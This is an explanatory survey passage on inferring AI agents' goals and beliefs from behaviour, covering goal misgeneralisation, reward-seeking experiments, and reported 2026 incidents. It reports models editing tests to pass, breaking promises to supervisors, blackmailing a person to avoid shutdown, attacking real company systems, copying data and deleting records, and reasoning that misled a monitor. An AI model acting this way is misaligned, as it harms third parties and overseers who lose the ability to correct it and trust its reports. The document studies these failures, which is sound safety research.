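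The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, an observer could ask the vaccine machine to run its cooler on 200 boxes and bet beforehand on whether more or fewer than k of them will stay cold. The value of k at which the machine changes its bet reveals the probability it acts on.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With more experience, the agents could handle deeper goals. Every agent still failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Yet the average error in the recovered model was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its conditions. Good average performance was therefore enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a simple environment.

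If an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach on the very next step, its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy is compatible with any value of a transition probability from 0 to 1. The agent can choose the better of two actions without knowing how good either one is. If electricity cost nothing, the vaccine machine would run its cooler whether this raised the chance that the vaccines stayed cold from 0.5 to 0.9 or from 0.01 to 0.02. Richens and Everitt can learn from single decisions only because they also vary the probabilities in the environment.

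These theorems recover the environment's true dynamics because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real world. To find an agent's mistakes, an observer would need the agent's own model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that their method recovers that model instead if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to it. The designer could then compare the model with the world and find an error such as a misjudged cooler. But the method would still require the agent to pursue each goal it was given, and the agent might not do so if its private utility differs from the intended one.

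The theorems also don't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and the second covers only environments the agent can observe completely.

### One record of behaviour, two opposite treatments

Designers usually have records of an agent's behaviour in one environment and want to predict its behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much such records can reveal about this, assuming that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

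Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It is about to meet patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. The table shows whether each of five equally common types of patient does well with A and with B. Neither the AI nor the observer can tell the types apart.

| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug (A, B) | With the drug, model 1 (A, B) | With the drug, model 2 (A, B) |
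|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | No | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | No | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | No | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| Share who do well | – | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both models fit all the training data perfectly, however much there is. An AI that has learned model 1 behaves identically to one that has learned model 2 until the drug arrives. Then the first AI chooses treatment B, and the second chooses treatment A.

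Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* between two decisions as the difference in the utility the AI expects from them. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already have healthy blood pressure. Among them, B helps one more type than A, which gives B an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. The data don't show how the other 60% will respond to the drug, so those patients could shift the gap by up to 0.6 in either direction. B's advantage over A is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and at most 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Either treatment could come out ahead, so the observer can't rule out either one.

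By the same reasoning, the observer could rule out A if B's advantage among patients who already have healthy blood pressure exceeded the share of patients who don't. Behavioural records are therefore most useful for predicting behaviour in new settings that resemble common situations in the old one.

The observer learns even less if the AI knows only that blood pressure will change, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision in this case, whatever the data. The AI's behaviour also can't reveal some of its other beliefs, such as its belief about whether its decisions would have had the same value for someone of a different sex or race.

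### What would narrow the range

The table shows how weaker assumptions affect the medical example. Each number is the lowest possible preference gap, and −1 means that we can learn nothing about the gap from the data.

| What the observer can assume | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's predictions are exactly right in training | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its predictions may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
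| It pursues a measure of health that agrees with the recorded one in at least 90% of the cases recorded as healthy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing links its own measure to the recorded one | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows matter most for detecting a gap between private and intended utility. Behaviour carries some information about new settings only if the designer knows something about how the two are related, such as that they usually agree in training. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect a connection, because it rewards agents for scoring well on the recorded measure, but trained agents can pursue something else when conditions change.

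Observers can also gather more evidence. Bellot and colleagues show that records from several environments give tighter limits than records from one, particularly if some of those environments already include part of the change. Testing the AI on patients who take the second drug would settle the medical example directly. Data about the new patients also help, even without records of how they respond to treatment. Knowing the causal structure helps too. If the observer and the AI both know that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, the observer can use patients who already have healthy blood pressure to help predict how the others will respond to the drug.

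Changing an agent's beliefs can distinguish between explanations of its behaviour when ordinary observation can't. If a friend tells the walker that the café is closed, someone who wanted coffee will probably turn back, while someone who wanted exercise will carry on. This test still relies on normative assumptions, namely that the walker believes the friend and plans sensibly, but these are easier to defend than a guess about what the walker wants.

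Developers of an artificial agent can also probe its internal state. Richens and colleagues note that this may uncover knowledge that the agent's policy doesn't reveal, for example when the agent understands its environment but plans badly. However, researchers usually have to choose which features to look for and train the probe to find them, so it can be unclear whether the agent already had the model or the probe learned it in training. A model recovered by any method may also use variables that people don't share, which is the translation problem that natural latents address.

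## How trained agents act on mistaken goals or beliefs

A trained agent that does the wrong thing may have learned the wrong goal, or it may be pursuing the right goal based on a false belief. Its behaviour in one setting often fits both explanations, as the walk to the closed café did. To help tell them apart, experimenters can move the object the agent is supposed to want, or change what the agent believes, and run it again.

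### Running right instead of getting the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

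This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct. In training, running right and getting the coin always earned the same reward, so more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers think the extra 3.63 percentage points plausibly came from avoiding obstacles better. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

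The agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times it got there. The critic, a network used in training to predict future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The same reward function had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin: moving right in the agent's behavior, and being near the wall in the critic's predictions.

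Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The original levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but not in the coin's placement, which was the one feature that separated the two goals.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without new rewards. Their proprietary method compares images from the new levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produces two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looks at an example of success under each and picks one. With that one choice, the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, without human input, got it in 65.42%. They tested the method only on this game, where a person can see the difference between the candidates at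 a glance.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

One could also say that the CoinRun agent wants the coin and falsely believes that coins are always on the right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose behaviour is harder to explain by a false belief. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, another character always visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced that character with one that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it was collecting penalties and its observations included its past reward.

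If the agent wanted reward and its only mistake was believing the guide was reliable, it should have stopped trusting the guide once it was penalised. The goal "follow the guide" explains its behaviour better. Another possibility is that the agent never learned to react to penalties, since following a good guide rarely brings any.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by an agent's abilities and behaviour, so they don't need to settle what it really wants. The agent must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The definition therefore also covers systems that learned without rewards. For example, they gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which questions about the value of each unknown came before the answer. When they then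 prompted it to evaluate 6 + 2, its output was "What's 6?"

### Why reward need not become the goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward can shape an agent that has no model of reward, which is a general reason to expect such results. The CoinRun agent received only the image on the screen as input. After a successful run, training strengthened whatever in the network had produced the moves, even if that was a tendency to run right, because the reward of 10 was the same whichever goal had earned it.

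Levine cites the essay alongside the CoinRun experiment and argues that a theory that predicts an agent's effective utility from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

Some trained agents may still seek reward. Language models trained on many automatically graded tasks are more likely to do so than the CoinRun agent, because working out what a grader checks can raise the score on almost any of these tasks, and a capable model may know a lot about how developers train models like it.

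### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept Turner's point and measure how much particular models do seek reward. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows the developers.

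Models sometimes recognise a test when the prompt states the grader's preference, so researchers used a less simple method to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

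Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, though they could finish their task only by using it. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from different points in the same training run, broke the promise.

| Version | If it had learned that the grader rewards completion | If it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
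| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The first belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and made the late version's odds about 68 times as high. Reward-seeking therefore seems to have grown during this run, at least on tasks of this kind. Neither version had gone through safety training, so the figures don't describe a finished product.

The documents may have changed more than the belief about the grader. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Comparing two opposite beliefs helps cancel out such side effects.

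The method also had to set the grader against another party. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues told a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership only that EU law required a certain programming style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers checked the final method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please.

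### When cheating in training spreads

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task properly. For instance, a model might edit the tests that check its program. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

Reward hacking doesn't require a general interest in reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about its grader. If all cheating were like this, developers could treat it as a narrow fault.

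A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggested that cheating can lead to much wider problems. They trained a model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, and also used invented documents of the kind described above. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. In tests unrelated to cheating at programming, it then pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent across all the study's tests, and lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, adding more varied safety training, and using *inoculation prompting*.

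Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable in that setting. The model may keep cheating and earning reward for it, but it misbehaves less in other settings.

The permission can affect what a model learns even if it changes neither the action nor the reward, because it changes what the action implies about the model's motives, given what the model knows. Suppose a model edits a test to make a faulty program pass. If the user wanted a working program, the edit goes against the user's wishes, and training strengthens whatever produced it, which may include a general readiness to do things that people don't want. If the instructions allowed the edit, a readiness to follow instructions is enough to produce it, and training is less likely to strengthen anything worse. On this account, a model's understanding of its training helps determine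 which goal it learns, as well as how it pursues that goal afterwards.

The same results would also appear if the model learned the bad behaviour in either case but connected it with the special prompt, because tests without the prompt would then miss it. Maxime Riché and a co-author raised this objection in early 2026, in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly argues that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Restoring the prompt, or something like it, after training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the misbehaviour comes back, the model's goals had changed less than they seemed to. Højmark and colleagues also regard inoculation prompting as only a partial remedy.

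A model may also learn to pursue its grader's approval, and misbehave wherever it expects that to win approval. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one choice of programming style, switching which style the grader preferred shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed its behaviour far less.

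Anthropic knowingly trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on exploitable tasks, and the results also fit this explanation. In 38% of runs of a simulation, this version attacked an outside company to get the answer to a test, while eight of Anthropic's production models never did. It appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader.

The text a model was trained on may also matter. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' results with open models. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misbehaviour varied between models and runs. In a separate 2025 study, Taylor and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant cheats, and only some of the models became misaligned in other ways. So learning to cheat doesn't always lead to other misbehaviour, but it may be more likely to in a model that has learned from text to associate cheating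 with bad intentions. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same model.

### When a model says that a scenario is real

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed a person to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several problems that surfaced in Anthropic's own Claude 4 models. In one version of the 2025 experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

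The model's stated belief was therefore closely related to its conduct, but this doesn't show that the belief caused it. The model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, and whatever made the model suspect that it was being tested might also have made blackmail less likely. To test whether the belief affects conduct, an experimenter would have to control what the model believes.

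Every scenario was a test, so the model was mistaken when it called one real. But blackmail would have been wrong even in a real situation, so the model's goal was not sound, even if the false belief caused the behavior. The comparison mainly suggests that tests can understate how badly a model would behave outside them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports further cases of misbehavior in newer models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

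### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, the reverse happened when models attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents during tests of hacking ability. In each test, a Claude model was given a fictional target with a secret to find and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

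- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a real company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. It then broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
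- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by accident. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, which another configuration error prevented, and it also entered an outside system.

Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. It had first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real targets were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

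### Why Anthropic judged the models misaligned

Anthropic identified *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and *recklessness* (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task). The evidence for both faults is strongest for Mythos 5.

Researchers took each piece of evidence Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed it separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The model could therefore recognise evidence of real systems but didn't use this ability while pursuing its task.

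Its answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Researchers replayed the incident up to various points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in about 88% of answers. Within 200 more actions, that fell to about 15%, even though evidence that the systems were real kept accumulating. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

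Suppose an agent values a step at b and counts the harm it would do as h if the systems are real. To maximize expected utility, the agent should take the step only if it puts the probability that they are real below b/h. Mythos 5 at one point put this probability at 5%, which would justify the step for an agent that counted the harm as less than 20 times the gain. When researchers asked why it was going ahead despite the risk, it lowered its estimate to 1–2%. At 2%, the harm could count for almost 50 times the gain and the step would still be justified. If an agent adjusts its stated probability to suit its decision, that probability can't justify the decision.

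The stated belief also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews records for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

A model can act recklessly without secretly knowing that its environment is real. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. It also looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which is unlikely to be part of a simulated exercise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal state found signs that it considered the environment real in 44 of the 234 actions where it had reasoned that the environment was simulated. But these tools can produce unfounded explanations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

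Some of the evidence suggests that the models made an honest mistake. They kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 also stopped following its original plan when researchers added a line stating outright that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet, which a model completely indifferent to real harm would have had no reason to do.

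### Changing the belief and keeping the task

In its most informative experiments, Anthropic changed one part of the original record and restarted the models from a point in it. The task stayed the same, so differences in behaviour could show which beliefs affected what the models did.

| Model | What researchers changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | Went ahead in about 45% of replays, much as before |
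| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the system was real | Never went ahead by the original route |
| Research model | Made a real company look fictional | Stopped in none of the replays, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | Inserted the thought that the situation was real | Stopped in every replay |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted on the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
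| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | Acted on the target in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a direct instruction forbidding access | Never acted on the target |

The signs of reality in the first row raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they hardly changed what it did. If a false belief had been the whole problem, correcting it should have changed the behaviour too. The plain statement worked better, but in 22% of the replays that included it, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

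Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real, stating this in 89% of answers. It mistakenly believed it had permission, which it claimed in 75% of answers. This explains why evidence about permission changed its behaviour and further evidence that the target was real didn't. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It had enough information to correct the belief but had hardly considered whether it had permission.

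The research model comes closest to having a sound goal and a false belief. After running many tests of whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica. Later, it recognised a real company and stopped attacking it. When researchers gave it a way to abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started from the loss of its target. But its reasoning was also biased. It took 31% of the evidence from its tests of the internet as a sign of reality, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece took 66% that way. Its decision to stop the attack may also have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

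Experiments of this kind don't separate beliefs from goals perfectly. A notice forbidding access is both an instruction and information, so a model might obey it without changing any belief about the world. The timing of a message also matters. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came last, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue on the same course. The replays also start from records that may already contain harmful steps, which can make further harmful steps more likely. Højmark and colleagues avoid some of these problems by instilling the belief before the task begins, but their method gives less control over which beliefs change.

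### Where the belief in a simulation came from

Training may have taught the models to expect simulations. Many training tasks use mock websites and applications, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing card numbers. This behaviour became less common as training went on. Anthropic found no single cause of the incident.

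An agent that expects a simulation too readily has an error in its model of the world. If it then concludes that harmful acts are acceptable because the situation is simulated, it is also wrong about what matters, and that error would remain even if it became better at recognising simulations. Both errors could have started in the same tasks.

Anthropic had also trained Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It now considers this a mistake. When it trained another version with more of these tasks, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

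In simulated versions of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%), which took such actions only after saying that the environment was a simulation. They were right in these tests, so the results can't show how often these models would mistake a real system for a simulation.
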